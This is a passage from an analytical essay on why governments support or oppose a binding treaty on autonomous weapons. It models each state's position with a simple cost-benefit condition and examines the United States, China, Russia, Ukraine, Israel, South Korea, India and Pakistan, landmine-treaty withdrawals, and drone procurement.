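Under the support condition, fear of China should make the United States more favorable to a ban. In the example of the great power facing a leaky ban, raising h from 12 to 20 brings p × h + r to 11, so the great power supports the ban. American policy has gone the other way, probably because rivalry affects the other quantities too. A government that fears another's weapons usually also distrusts its promises, which lowers p. If p falls to 0.4, the total drops to 9 and the great power opposes the ban again. Rivalry also raises a, because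 the government's own weapons become more valuable as a counter to its rival's. Two countries could therefore fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer and would have kept, because neither trusts the other to keep it.

Military advantage may explain why the United States has steadily opposed a binding treaty, but it does not explain why the American vote at the UN changed from yes to no. The Biden administration promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, but neither it nor the Trump administration accepted a binding treaty. The vote changed only under President Trump, and America's military prospects cannot have changed much between December 2024 and the vote in late 2025. The two administrations probably differed more in how much they valued being seen to support the norm.

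The Trump administration's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 openly seeks American dominance in military AI and an "AI-first" fighting force. In February the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Creutz sees the episode as resistance to binding limits on military AI. The Pentagon gave up a leading supplier rather than accept such limits, which suggests that it values its freedom of action highly. But the dispute was also about whether a company may set conditions on what the armed forces do, and a government could object to that without planning to use fully autonomous weapons.

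*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, urged the United States and China to address military AI through pragmatic dialogue. Such talks could matter more to both governments than a global treaty. A treaty with 128 members has little value to the United States if it doubts China's compliance, whereas even a modest arrangement that both could check would make each more confident that the other was complying.

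### China's support for a ban "when conditions are mature"

China has promised to support a binding ban once "conditions are mature," which first requires governments to agree on a working definition and on what the rules would cover. Meanwhile, China continues to build weapons with autonomous functions. Besides the armed robot dog and the Jiutian drone carrier, Creutz mentions reports that China is developing autonomous weapons in cooperation with Russia.

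Chinese defence firms have displayed precision-strike systems that use AI and battlefield command tools based on large language models, according to *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a report by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The institution expects China to interpret "human control" as supervision by someone who can intervene, rather than a person's approval of each attack. That would leave room for swarms that choose their own targets. India is a military rival of China, and this is a prediction about how officials will use a phrase, not evidence about a weapon in service. But China's own wording allows this interpretation, because it requires only that a person can suspend a weapon at any time, which a supervisor can do without approving any attack.

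A government can sincerely support a ban on weapons it is building. Even a great power that would welcome an effective ban would be foolish to disarm before the ban existed. If China believes that a treaty could bind the United States, for example, it can want one and still arm itself until then.

A less generous explanation is that China gives up almost nothing by supporting a ban. For a ban as narrow as the one it has proposed, a and h are both close to zero, so even a small positive r makes support worthwhile. Creutz argues that China's rhetoric and votes let it look like a responsible great power while it invests heavily in autonomous warfare.

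Official Chinese documents fit this explanation fairly well. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, has a chapter titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". But it makes no commitment to restrict any specific weapon system, as Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) pointed out. In a working paper submitted to the CCW the same month, China praised the convention as a platform for agreeing on "possible recommendations on options" for these weapons. That is a much weaker aim than the instrument whose elements the GGE was already drafting.

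China may also be waiting to support a ban until it has caught up with the United States or overtaken it. The support condition implies that a country that thought it was behind and likely to stay there should want a ban soon, while it would give up little. China's lack of urgency suggests that it expects to gain from the weapons, or that it doubts a ban would restrain the United States.

Two events in autumn 2026 were a small test of how seriously China takes its own condition. In September the GGE adopted a definition by consensus, and therefore with China's consent, that met at least part of what China had asked for. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the First Committee then called for negotiations on 29 October. China abstained, although the resolution removed two likely objections by leaving the talks in Geneva and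 committing nobody to a treaty. China may have thought that the definition was still too vague or that too much about the scope of the rules remained open, but abstaining on such a mild text suggests that more than definitions stood in the way. Because consensus requires China's agreement, China can always decide for itself that conditions are not yet mature.

### Russia and the wish for equal standing

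The idea that powerful states oppose limits to protect their weapons fits Russia less well than it fits the United States. Analysts have generally placed Russia behind the United States and China in AI. It has fewer researchers and less investment, and it depends heavily on foreign hardware. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, it has also faced sanctions and lost many specialists. One might expect a country in that position to want limits on the leaders. If Russia's gain from the weapons were 5, with h at 12, p at 0.5 and r at 1, the total would be 7 and Russia would support a ban. However, it has opposed one throughout the talks.

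Mistrust could account for this. If Russia expected the United States to evade a ban, it might put p at 0.3, which gives a total of 4.6 and makes opposition sensible. The war in Ukraine, a testing ground for drones that work with less and less human oversight, may also have raised Russia's estimate of what the weapons are worth. But Russia opposed new rules for years before 2022, so the war cannot be the original reason.

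Alternatively, Russia may see the treaty itself as a disadvantage because it expects other governments to write the rules and use them against it. In that case r is negative. If r is −2 and p is back at 0.5, the total is 4, and Russia opposes the ban even though it believes the ban would work reasonably well. Creutz identifies Russia's main concerns as securing an equal right to take part in the debate and promoting multipolarity, a world with several centres of power rather than one dominated by the United States. In this view, both concerns express Russia's identity as a great power.

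At CCW meetings between 2014 and early 2022, Russian diplomats often objected to who was making the rules as well as to the rules themselves. In 2018 Russia opposed dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of some states. A year later it argued that judging whether human control was "meaningful" was purely subjective and could serve narrow national interests. It made similar complaints about other treaties. In 2017 it called the convention banning cluster munitions a politicised document, with a definition written to preserve certain countries' military advantages.

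These statements are hard to interpret. Russia's complaint about cluster munitions was about military advantage as much as respect. A government that only wanted to avoid restrictions would also have reason to talk about equality and sovereignty, because they sound better than a plain refusal. Researchers who explain the Russian position by identity argue that identity shapes what Russian leaders think their interests are, but they do not usually claim to have proved that it caused the position. Identity also does not easily explain the timing, since Russia's desire for recognition is old but its arguments have changed. In 2017 it accepted that the idea of meaningful human control might be useful, and by 2019 it was dismissing the idea as unrelated to law.

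Russia's conduct in November 2026 is better evidence because Russia lost some goodwill over it. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and booby traps and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explained that Russia would accept the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member state complained about a breach, the whole slot would have to stop. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

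Neither meeting dealt with autonomous weapons, so Russia is unlikely to have stopped them to protect a weapons programme. It may have wanted to silence criticism of the war, or to use up time before the Review Conference opened the following Monday. Delay is a somewhat less likely motive because the United States, which also opposed a treaty and would have benefited from the delay, objected to Russia's conditions. The quarrel seems to have been mainly about who may criticise Russia in a forum where it considers itself an equal of the other great powers. That concerns Russia's status, although avoiding criticism also has practical benefits.

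Around two in the morning on the last night of the Review Conference, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. These events are harder to assess because Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting.

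If this account is accurate, Russia fought over wording that could not have forced it to give up any weapons, because it could still have vetoed whatever the negotiators produced. Its diplomats may not have wanted to be seen yielding to a majority. They may also have been cautious, since a mandate to negotiate prohibitions creates expectations and makes a later veto more embarrassing. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, which may have been true or may have been a way to extract concessions.

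Sources also disagree about Russia's attitude to voluntary rules, which matters for the argument about status. In May 2026 Creutz wrote that Russia opposed any regulation, binding or not. Military advantage alone does not easily explain that position, because a state can ignore a voluntary text. By October Løvold was describing both Russia and the United States as preferring voluntary guidelines to a protocol. If Russia has come to accept guidelines, it probably objects more to being bound by international rules than to the rules as such.

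### How governments display military AI

Status also affects how governments describe and display their weapons. Researchers who have compared American and Chinese strategy papers argue that both governments use autonomous weapons as symbols in a contest for world leadership, and that vague definitions help them do it. Such definitions let a government hint to its rivals that its machines are very capable while assuring diplomats that people remain in control. The United States speaks of both dominance and careful compliance with the law, while China presents itself as a source of responsible governance and also exhibits armed robots.

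It is hard to prove that such displays are meant for prestige, because a weapon also has to be visible to deter anyone, and deterrence is a military advantage. Organisers who exhibit an armed robot dog may want to worry foreign generals, attract buyers, impress television audiences at home, or all three.

Another weakness of status as an explanation is that it can account for almost any position. China seeks recognition by sounding responsible, Russia by refusing to let others set its rules, and a small country such as Austria may gain standing by leading the campaign for a treaty. To make the theory testable, a researcher would have to specify what kind of recognition a government wants, and from whom, before looking at its position.

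### Evidence that could separate advantage from status

The most useful evidence would come from offers that changed a government's standing but not the military consequences. If Russia rejected limits that Austria drafted, then accepted the same limits, with the same members, in a text it wrote jointly with the United States, military advantage could not explain the difference. Nuclear arms control comes close to such a case, because Russian leaders have treated parity with the United States as a mark of rank and have accepted limits in treaties between the two countries. But those treaties also restrained Russia's main rival in ways Russia could verify, so military advantage explains them too.

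Changes in military capability offer another way to test whether a country's position depends on military advantage. If Russia's did, it should have been more open to limits when it was furthest behind and less open as its forces gained experience with drones. Russia resisted binding rules both before and after 2022, which is some evidence against a simple version of the advantage explanation. Concern about advantage could still explain its resistance if Russia has always expected other countries to cheat.

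Spending can also help show whether a government wants a weapon mainly for prestige or for combat. A few are enough for parades, but a government that wants to win battles with the weapon needs large numbers, trained crews and spare parts, and may prefer to keep its best features secret. Private records would be better evidence because they could show whether officials worried more about losing a capability or about accepting rules that others had written. Governments rarely release such records while the dispute is still going on.

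Comparing many countries is a more practical method, and the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf has used statistics to study which states support a ban. However, the strongest military powers also tend to care most about being treated as great powers, so the military and status explanations often predict the same position. Countries with only one of these characteristics are more informative. Israel and South Korea have advanced weapons industries but do not claim to be world powers, and both oppose a treaty. Great-power identity cannot explain their opposition, although it may owe more to dangerous neighbours than to any hope of superiority. India claims a larger role in the world but worries about a widening technology gap. It also opposes a treaty, which is closer to what the status explanation would predict.

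France does not fit either explanation easily. It has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a large arms industry and a strong sense of its own importance, yet it accepts a partial ban. France may see little military value in the weapons it would ban, in which case it gives up little by supporting the ban. That would fit the advantage explanation, but only if advantage depends on which weapons a government thinks it needs rather than on how powerful it is.

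## The threats a country faces

Israel and South Korea don't claim to be world powers, but both oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons and both have armed enemies nearby. A government that expects an attack may find it harder to give up a useful weapon than one that feels safe. Creutz reports that states developing autonomous weapons defend them partly on these grounds, arguing that the weapons save soldiers' lives, free people for other work, analyse data faster than a human can and keep working when communications fail. These arguments justify different amounts of autonomy.

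### Jamming, speed and scarce soldiers

A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, using video the drone sends back. The pilot often loses the picture shortly before impact, because a jammer near the target drowns out the signal and hills or buildings block it as the drone descends. The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks the vehicle and steers into it. Because a person has already found, identified and selected the target, most terminal guidance probably falls outside the GGE's 2026 definition of an autonomous weapon.

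Drones need more autonomy when jamming covers a wider area. If a drone loses contact with its pilot twenty kilometres from the target area, nobody can mark a target for it. It must either fly to fixed coordinates, which is little use against anything that moves, or find and select a target by itself. But Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and limits range. Jamming is therefore a good argument for automatic target selection only where cables, better radios and terminal guidance all fail.

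The need for speed justifies automatic target selection only against a narrow class of targets. A missile flying at 850 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in under 30 seconds. In that time a ship's crew has to detect it, decide that it is hostile and fire, perhaps at several missiles at once. A crew that had to approve each shot might lose the ship, so navies run guns such as the Phalanx in automatic mode. The same reasoning does not cover a drone that hunts parked trucks, because a person usually has time to check the target before it moves.

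In a large drone raid, a crew may not have time to judge every drone, even though most fly slowly enough for a person to judge any one of them. Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025.

An army short of soldiers has good reason to automate flying, searching and guarding, but much less reason to stop asking a person before it fires, because most of the time automation saves comes from tasks other than approving attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot spends 20 minutes flying a drone to an area and searching it, then 30 seconds checking the target and approving the attack. That pilot can carry out about three attacks an hour. If software did the flying and searching, the same person could approve up to 120 an hour. Automating the approval as well would save only the last 30 seconds per attack.

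The case for removing human approval becomes much stronger when jamming and a shortage of soldiers occur together. One person can approve 120 attacks an hour only if all the drones can reach that person by radio. If jamming prevents this and the army has too few pilots to control each drone from close by, it must either let machines select their own targets or make fewer attacks.

### Ukraine

Ukraine comes closer to that situation than any other country. It faces a larger enemy, a long front, dense jamming and nightly raids on its cities. The UN human rights office verified 15,280 civilians killed or injured there in the first eight months of 2026, 55 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine war ‘a human rights catastrophe’ that must end, says Türk* (2026). Civilian casualties are only a rough measure of what an army needs, but they show why few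 Ukrainians would want their government to give up a weapon that works.

Terminal guidance spread through Ukraine's forces from 2024. That year, an official at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, estimated that ordinary piloted drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that drones with AI guidance could reach about 80 per cent. At those rates, hitting a target takes on average two to three ordinary drones or 1.25 guided ones. The agency promotes the technology and has an incentive to be optimistic, but even half the improvement would matter to an army that is short of pilots.

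In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The order was large for a new technology but small beside the millions of drones Ukraine was building each year, so most of its attack drones in 2025 probably still depended on a pilot until impact.

In May 2026, Creutz still considered it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed anyone. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed strong concern at reports that fully autonomous drones were killing people in Ukraine, according to AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026). He called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. Such reports are hard to check because, from the ground, a drone pursuing a truck that its pilot marked looks the same as one that chose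 the truck itself.

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers generally say that a person chooses the target, which is accurate for terminal guidance, but they have not promised that this will continue. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step".

Danger does not always make a government a vocal opponent of new rules. Despite its war with Russia, Ukraine was not among the twelve states that the Future of Life Institute's guide listed as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2025. In an October 2025 statement on conventional weapons to the General Assembly's First Committee, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) supported the CCW, condemned Russia's use of cluster munitions and complained of the drones and missiles that Iran and North Korea had sent to Russia, but did not mention autonomous weapons. The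 delegation also aligned itself with the European Union's statement, but the EU is divided on the subject, so this committed Ukraine to little.

Ukraine has reason to stay silent about binding rules on autonomous weapons. It relies for money and arms on European governments, many of which want such rules, but it also needs drones that can attack without a radio link. InternetUA's *США, росія й Ізраїль виступили проти переговорів про обмеження розвитку «роботів-убивць»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Review Conference, mentions critics who count attack drones with a lock-on function among the weapons that worry them. A treaty that broad would cover Ukraine's terminal guidance. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. This preserved both countries' freedom to use these weapons, so Ukraine had no need to argue against a treaty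 in Geneva.

### Israel and South Korea

Speed matters most in Israel's defences. Its enemies have fired rockets, missiles and drones at it for years, and rockets from Gaza or southern Lebanon can land in well under a minute. Israel's Iron Dome system calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Its Trophy system, fitted to tanks, detects an approaching anti-tank missile and destroys it without waiting for the crew. Few governments object to such defences. The Harpy drone is more controversial, and the need for speed does not explain why Israel uses it. Harpy lets Israel attack air defences without risking pilots, a reason closer to the manpower argument.

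At the Review Conference, Israel openly opposed binding rules alongside the United States and Russia, according to InternetUA. But its UN votes have not closely matched the level of danger it faces. Israel abstained in December 2024, fourteen months after Hamas's attack of October 2023, and voted against only once the United States was doing so too. The threat probably explains why Israel wants the weapons, while relations with Washington may explain when it began voting against.

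South Korea's strongest argument for autonomous weapons is its shortage of soldiers. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 in 2025, mainly because the country has fewer young men to conscript. North Korea has more than a million people in uniform. Guarding the border between them takes many soldiers but involves very little shooting, so it suits machines. In the 2000s a Samsung company developed a sentry gun for this border that could detect intruders and, reportedly, fire without an operator. Officials said a soldier would give the order to fire. Even with that rule, the gun helps with the shortage, because it saves soldiers months of watching and approving the rare shot takes very little of a person's time. Jamming or a mass attack would weaken the case for requiring human approval.

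South Korean diplomats are more cautious than Israel's. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, South Korea wanted talks to continue in the CCW and stressed the importance of "bringing all major states into the process". This matters to South Korea because its dangerous neighbour, North Korea, is not a party to the CCW, so a protocol there would bind the South but not the North. Israel has the same problem with Iran, which has not joined either, and with Hamas and Hezbollah, which are not states. South Korea and Israel also export these weapons, so the threats they face may not be their only reason for resisting a treaty.

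### Why danger can push either way

Under the support condition, a state backs a ban when p × h + r is greater than a. A threat raises both a, the gain from the state's own weapons, and h, the harm from its enemy's. It has much less effect on r, the value the state places on the norm. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a threat triples both a and h.

| State | Danger | a | h | p | r | p × h + r | Position |
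|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can build good weapons | Low | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Supports |
| Can build good weapons | Three times higher | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Opposes |
| Can build few | Low | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Supports |
| Can build few | Three times higher | 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | Supports |

A state that can build good autonomous weapons supports a ban in quiet times only because it values the norm. Suppose the ban would take away weapons worth 2 to the state and protect it from harm worth 1, while the state values the norm at 2. The net loss of 1 is then smaller than the value of the norm. But that loss grows in proportion to danger, so once danger has more than doubled, the state no longer supports the ban. A state that can build few weapons gains more in protection than it gives up, so danger strengthens its support.

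Danger can also lower p, the share of the harm that a ban would remove, as it probably does between the United States and China. If p falls to zero, a state supports a ban only when r is greater than a, which will seldom be true for a threatened state that has a use for the weapons. Singapore came close to making this argument at the September meeting. It also wanted binding rules, but warned that a treaty without the states most capable in these weapons "would then hardly be considered effective".

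### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a useful test of whether danger can overturn a humanitarian commitment. Russia never joined, so its neighbours had little reason from the start to expect it to give up mines, and their membership depended on valuing the norm more than the mines. Mines are also relevant because a buried mine is a crude machine that attacks whoever steps on it without any human decision at that moment, although diplomats usually keep mines out of the debate on autonomous weapons.

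In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic states notified the UN in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. The treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

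Within months, rising danger led five democracies to abandon their binding commitment to a ban on anti-personnel mines, because they had come to value the mines more. All five said they would continue to respect humanitarian law. Poland and Finland had joined the ban as recently as 2012, and their governments are unlikely to have changed their view of what mines do to civilians since then.

The five states that decided to leave the landmine treaty (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland) have taken different positions on autonomous weapons. All of them voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023. Since then the Baltic states and Poland have abstained in the First Committee, as has Romania, which stayed in the landmine treaty. Creutz thinks the abstaining states probably want to keep their options open against Russia. By 2025 Estonia and Poland also opposed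 a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Finland supports the two-tier position but has not said clearly whether it wants such a treaty. In September 2025, two months after giving notice that it would leave the landmine treaty, it joined the other Nordic countries among the 42 states that called the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The threats these four governments face are a plausible cause of their abstentions, but the timing does not fit exactly. They voted for the first resolution nearly two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The later resolutions also asked for more than the first, so some of the four governments may have abstained because of the text.

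Finland's behaviour is harder to explain by danger alone, since the country has a longer border with Russia than any other EU member. It may have less to lose from a declaration about where negotiations should start, which restricts nothing, than from a ban on mines, which have an obvious use along 1,340 kilometres of forest. Governments that face a threat from Russia also reach different conclusions. Norway borders Russia and belongs to the same alliance as Finland, but it has stayed in the landmine treaty and helped to submit the November 2025 working paper on autonomous weapons. Its border is much shorter, however, and runs through thinly populated Arctic land.

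The withdrawals also mean that supporters of a future treaty on autonomous weapons now have to consider whether a government that accepts limits in peacetime will keep them once it expects an invasion. In March 2026 Le Poidevin listed the withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for the talks on these weapons.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan threaten each other, but Pakistan supports binding rules on autonomous weapons and India resists them, so threat alone does not explain their positions. Pakistan was among the earliest supporters of a ban. The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots* listed it in 2014 with Cuba, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican. Pakistan kept its position after May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days and sent large numbers of drones across their border. Six months later, it added its name to the joint working paper on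 autonomous weapons.

Pakistan seems willing to ban a weapon when India is likely to have more and better versions of it, and unwilling when the weapon is cheap and helps the weaker side. Concern for humanitarian law cannot explain much of this. Pakistan has stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, arguing that it needs mines to defend its long border. India has stayed out of both treaties for similar reasons.

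India has to consider China as well as Pakistan. Suppose India would gain 8 from its own autonomous weapons and suffer harm of 4 from Pakistan's and 6 from China's. A ban might remove half the harm from Pakistan but only a tenth of the harm from China, especially if it used China's narrow definition. That would spare India 2.6. With r at 1, the total is 3.6, far below the 8 India would give up, so India would not support a ban. Suppose Pakistan would gain 4 from its own weapons and suffer harm of 8 from India's. If a ban removed half of that harm, Pakistan's total would be 5, which is enough for it to support one.

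These numbers are invented, but India's statements fit the reasoning. At the September 2026 meeting, its ambassador said that states "inhabit different security realities" and asked for more time to deliberate. India also warned against stigmatising new technology and against rules that would hold back legitimate research. The ambassador did not name China, and a government mainly interested in building up its arms industry could have said the same things.

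Pakistan's position may be less firm than its long record suggests. Supporting a ban has had no downside for it under the consensus rule, and lets it criticise India. Pakistan also has close military ties with China and Turkey, both of which make advanced drones. If they gave it weapons as good as India's, it would gain more from such weapons, and under the support condition its enthusiasm for a ban should fade.

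### Endangered states that want binding rules

Other states cite their own insecurity as a reason for a treaty. West African governments, led by Sierra Leone, have pressed for a regional ban. In a 2024 communiqué from Freetown, they argued that terrorism, criminal networks and armed conflict make Africa more vulnerable to autonomous weapons than other continents. They fear that armed groups will acquire such weapons, and few of these governments could build enough to gain an advantage. Mali, which has fought jihadist groups for more than a decade, voted against the 2023 resolution. Its military government depended on Russian support at the time, which may have influenced the vote more than the war did.

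The State of Palestine, a party to the CCW, made a more direct appeal at the September meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and any designed or used to target people. The delegate also complained that armed forces test such technology on people in poorer countries, including Palestinians, before companies sell it abroad. Palestine has no comparable weapons to give up and expects to be targeted with them, so the danger it faces strengthens its case for a ban.

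The Philippines is harder to explain, because it has armed forces and is trying to modernise them. Its ships regularly confront Chinese vessels in the South China Sea, and drones that find and attack ships without a radio link would suit a weaker navy. Yet it supports a mandate to negotiate and told the September meeting that great military powers should not dominate the discussion. It may expect China to gain far more from these weapons than it would, or it may count on the United States, its treaty ally, to supply the firepower. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states are also allied with the United States but border Russia, and most of them have chosen to keep their options open.

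## Arms industries and what governments buy

The Philippines buys its major weapons abroad, and according to SIPRI its two largest suppliers in recent years have been South Korea and Israel. Both suppliers oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while the Philippines wants negotiations on one to start. A country that sells weapons may have more to lose from limits than one that only buys them. If this explains the disagreement, arms exporters should be more likely than importers to oppose a treaty.

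### How firms could shape a government's position

A ban on a weapon ends its export sales, which often make the weapon cheaper for the country that developed it. A country with a small army, for example, can spread the cost of developing a missile over foreign orders. A ban also threatens jobs, which matters especially where one factory employs many of a district's voters. Ministries rarely have enough engineers to judge the newest software, so they take advice from manufacturers, which are unlikely to recommend banning their own products. Ministers who have already spent heavily on a drone will also be reluctant to tell parliament that the country has agreed never to use it.

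Some governments also fear that rules on weapons will restrict civilian technology. The cameras, chips and recognition software that let a drone find a tank are also used in cars and farm machinery, and a treaty might lead supplier countries to limit trade in them. Countries that import most of their technology have the most reason to worry about this, even if they have no arms industry.

In the support condition, export income is part of a, the gain a state gives up by accepting a ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small state gains 2 from having autonomous weapons in its own forces and 3 from exporting them, so a is 5. Its rivals' weapons cause it a harm of 4. A ban would remove half of that harm, and the state values the norm at 2, so p × h + r is 4.

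| Case | Military gain | Export income the ban would end | a | p × h + r | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Supports |
| Exporter, ban covers all its sales | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Opposes |
| Exporter, ban covers a tenth of its sales | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4 | Supports |

A narrower ban would probably also protect the state less. But even if p fell to 0.2 in the last case, the total would be 2.8 and the state would still support the ban. An arms industry therefore gives a government a reason to narrow a ban as well as to oppose one.

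### The dividing line in Geneva

Mei Ching Liu and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, took part in the GGE's March 2026 session. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published later that month, they blamed the deadlock on geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries. Arms companies do not take part in the GGE themselves, but Liu and Harjani saw an "obvious dividing line in the room" between states that earn considerable income from arms exports and states that only buy weapons. They wrote that the exporters raised their concerns indirectly, by warning that the group's work could hamper innovation and access to technology.

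People who attend a meeting can learn things a transcript leaves out, such as which delegations consult each other during breaks and which phrases a delegate keeps defending after conceding others. But they cannot see the instructions a delegate received from home, or know whether a ministry talked to manufacturers before writing them. Liu and Harjani inferred the industrial motive from what delegates said and who said it. They did not name the countries on either side of the divide, which makes it hard to compare their impression with export figures.

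The warning about access to technology is weak evidence of an exporter's interest, because a country with a large arms industry usually has the technology already. India, which raised a similar worry in September, is one of the world's largest arms importers. In 2019 the whole GGE, including arms importers, accepted a guiding principle that its work should not hamper access to peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

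Commercial and military motives are also hard to separate in negotiations, because many large arms exporters are military powers with dangerous rivals. An American delegate who objects to a paragraph may be protecting an arms company, a war plan against China, or both. Purchases can help distinguish the two motives by showing whether a government wanted a weapon before or after an industry existed to sell it.

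### LUCAS and the new American drone industry

The United States is the world's largest arms exporter and opposes a treaty, but the industrial explanation fits it less well than these facts suggest. Its largest recent effort to buy drones began with what its armed forces had seen on other countries' battlefields.

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a drone that flies to its target and explodes on impact. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed it by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed. According to *LUCAS*, a newsletter post on defence purchasing, the company unveiled the drone in July 2025 and won a $30 million contract for initial production. American forces used it in combat seven months after the unveiling, in the war on Iran. Fortune (2026) quoted US Central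 Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, as saying these were the first one-way attack drones it had used in combat. The newsletter puts the price at $35,000 to $40,000 each, about 1.7 per cent of the cost of a Tomahawk cruise missile.

Liu and Harjani cite LUCAS to show that autonomous weapons are no longer a theoretical problem, but they describe only a drone that navigates autonomously towards a target. If a crew chose the building and the time of the strike, LUCAS falls outside the GGE's definition, as a cruise missile does. DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, reports that LUCAS has "autonomy, anti-jamming and swarming capabilities". Drones that divide targets among themselves could fall inside the definition, depending on how much the crew decided before launch.

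*The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, by the defence analysts Horowitz and Kahn, uses "precise mass" to mean fighting with large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. This requires factories that can produce them, and the Pentagon did not think it had enough capacity. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (the Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a billion-dollar programme to "kickstart U.S. industrial capacity" and bring prices down. If a ministry has to create its own suppliers, they are unlikely to be the reason for its policy, at least at the start.

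Those suppliers could gain influence later, as they hire workers and build plants. LUCAS may produce less of this pressure than older weapons, because robotic factories in shipping containers overseas would employ few American voters. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported that the company Machina had won $9 million to show that its robots could build the drone at remote locations.

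### The Autonomous Warfare Command and its budget

Until 2026 each American armed service ran its own drone programmes. In late June Hegseth signed a memo that put most of them under one manager, who reports to the deputy defense secretary. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026), the manager would control all ground vehicles, small aircraft, almost all surface vessels, and the software for autonomy and swarming. Large uncrewed aircraft, such as those meant to fly beside fighter jets, stayed outside the manager's control. By November the new office had sent Central Command more than 25,000 systems that year, including equipment for shooting down enemy drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

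On 30 September Hegseth announced a bigger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have some of the powers of an armed service and would combine buying weapons with using them. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Under a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the team must nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

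Congress has been much less enthusiastic than the Pentagon about paying for the drone effort. According to *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law firm's analysis in Inside Government Contracts, the administration requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 financial year. The group, which is behind much of the drone effort, had previously received about $226 million. All the drone and counter-drone items in the request came to nearly $74 billion. Almost all of the group's new money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

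According to its Republican summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a bill that has not become law, provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The committee moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money into the regular budget, but only $3 billion of its additional funding went to the autonomous warfare group. The bill also has $40.6 billion for long-term contracts to build more of nine established missiles, including the Patriot interceptor and the Tomahawk.

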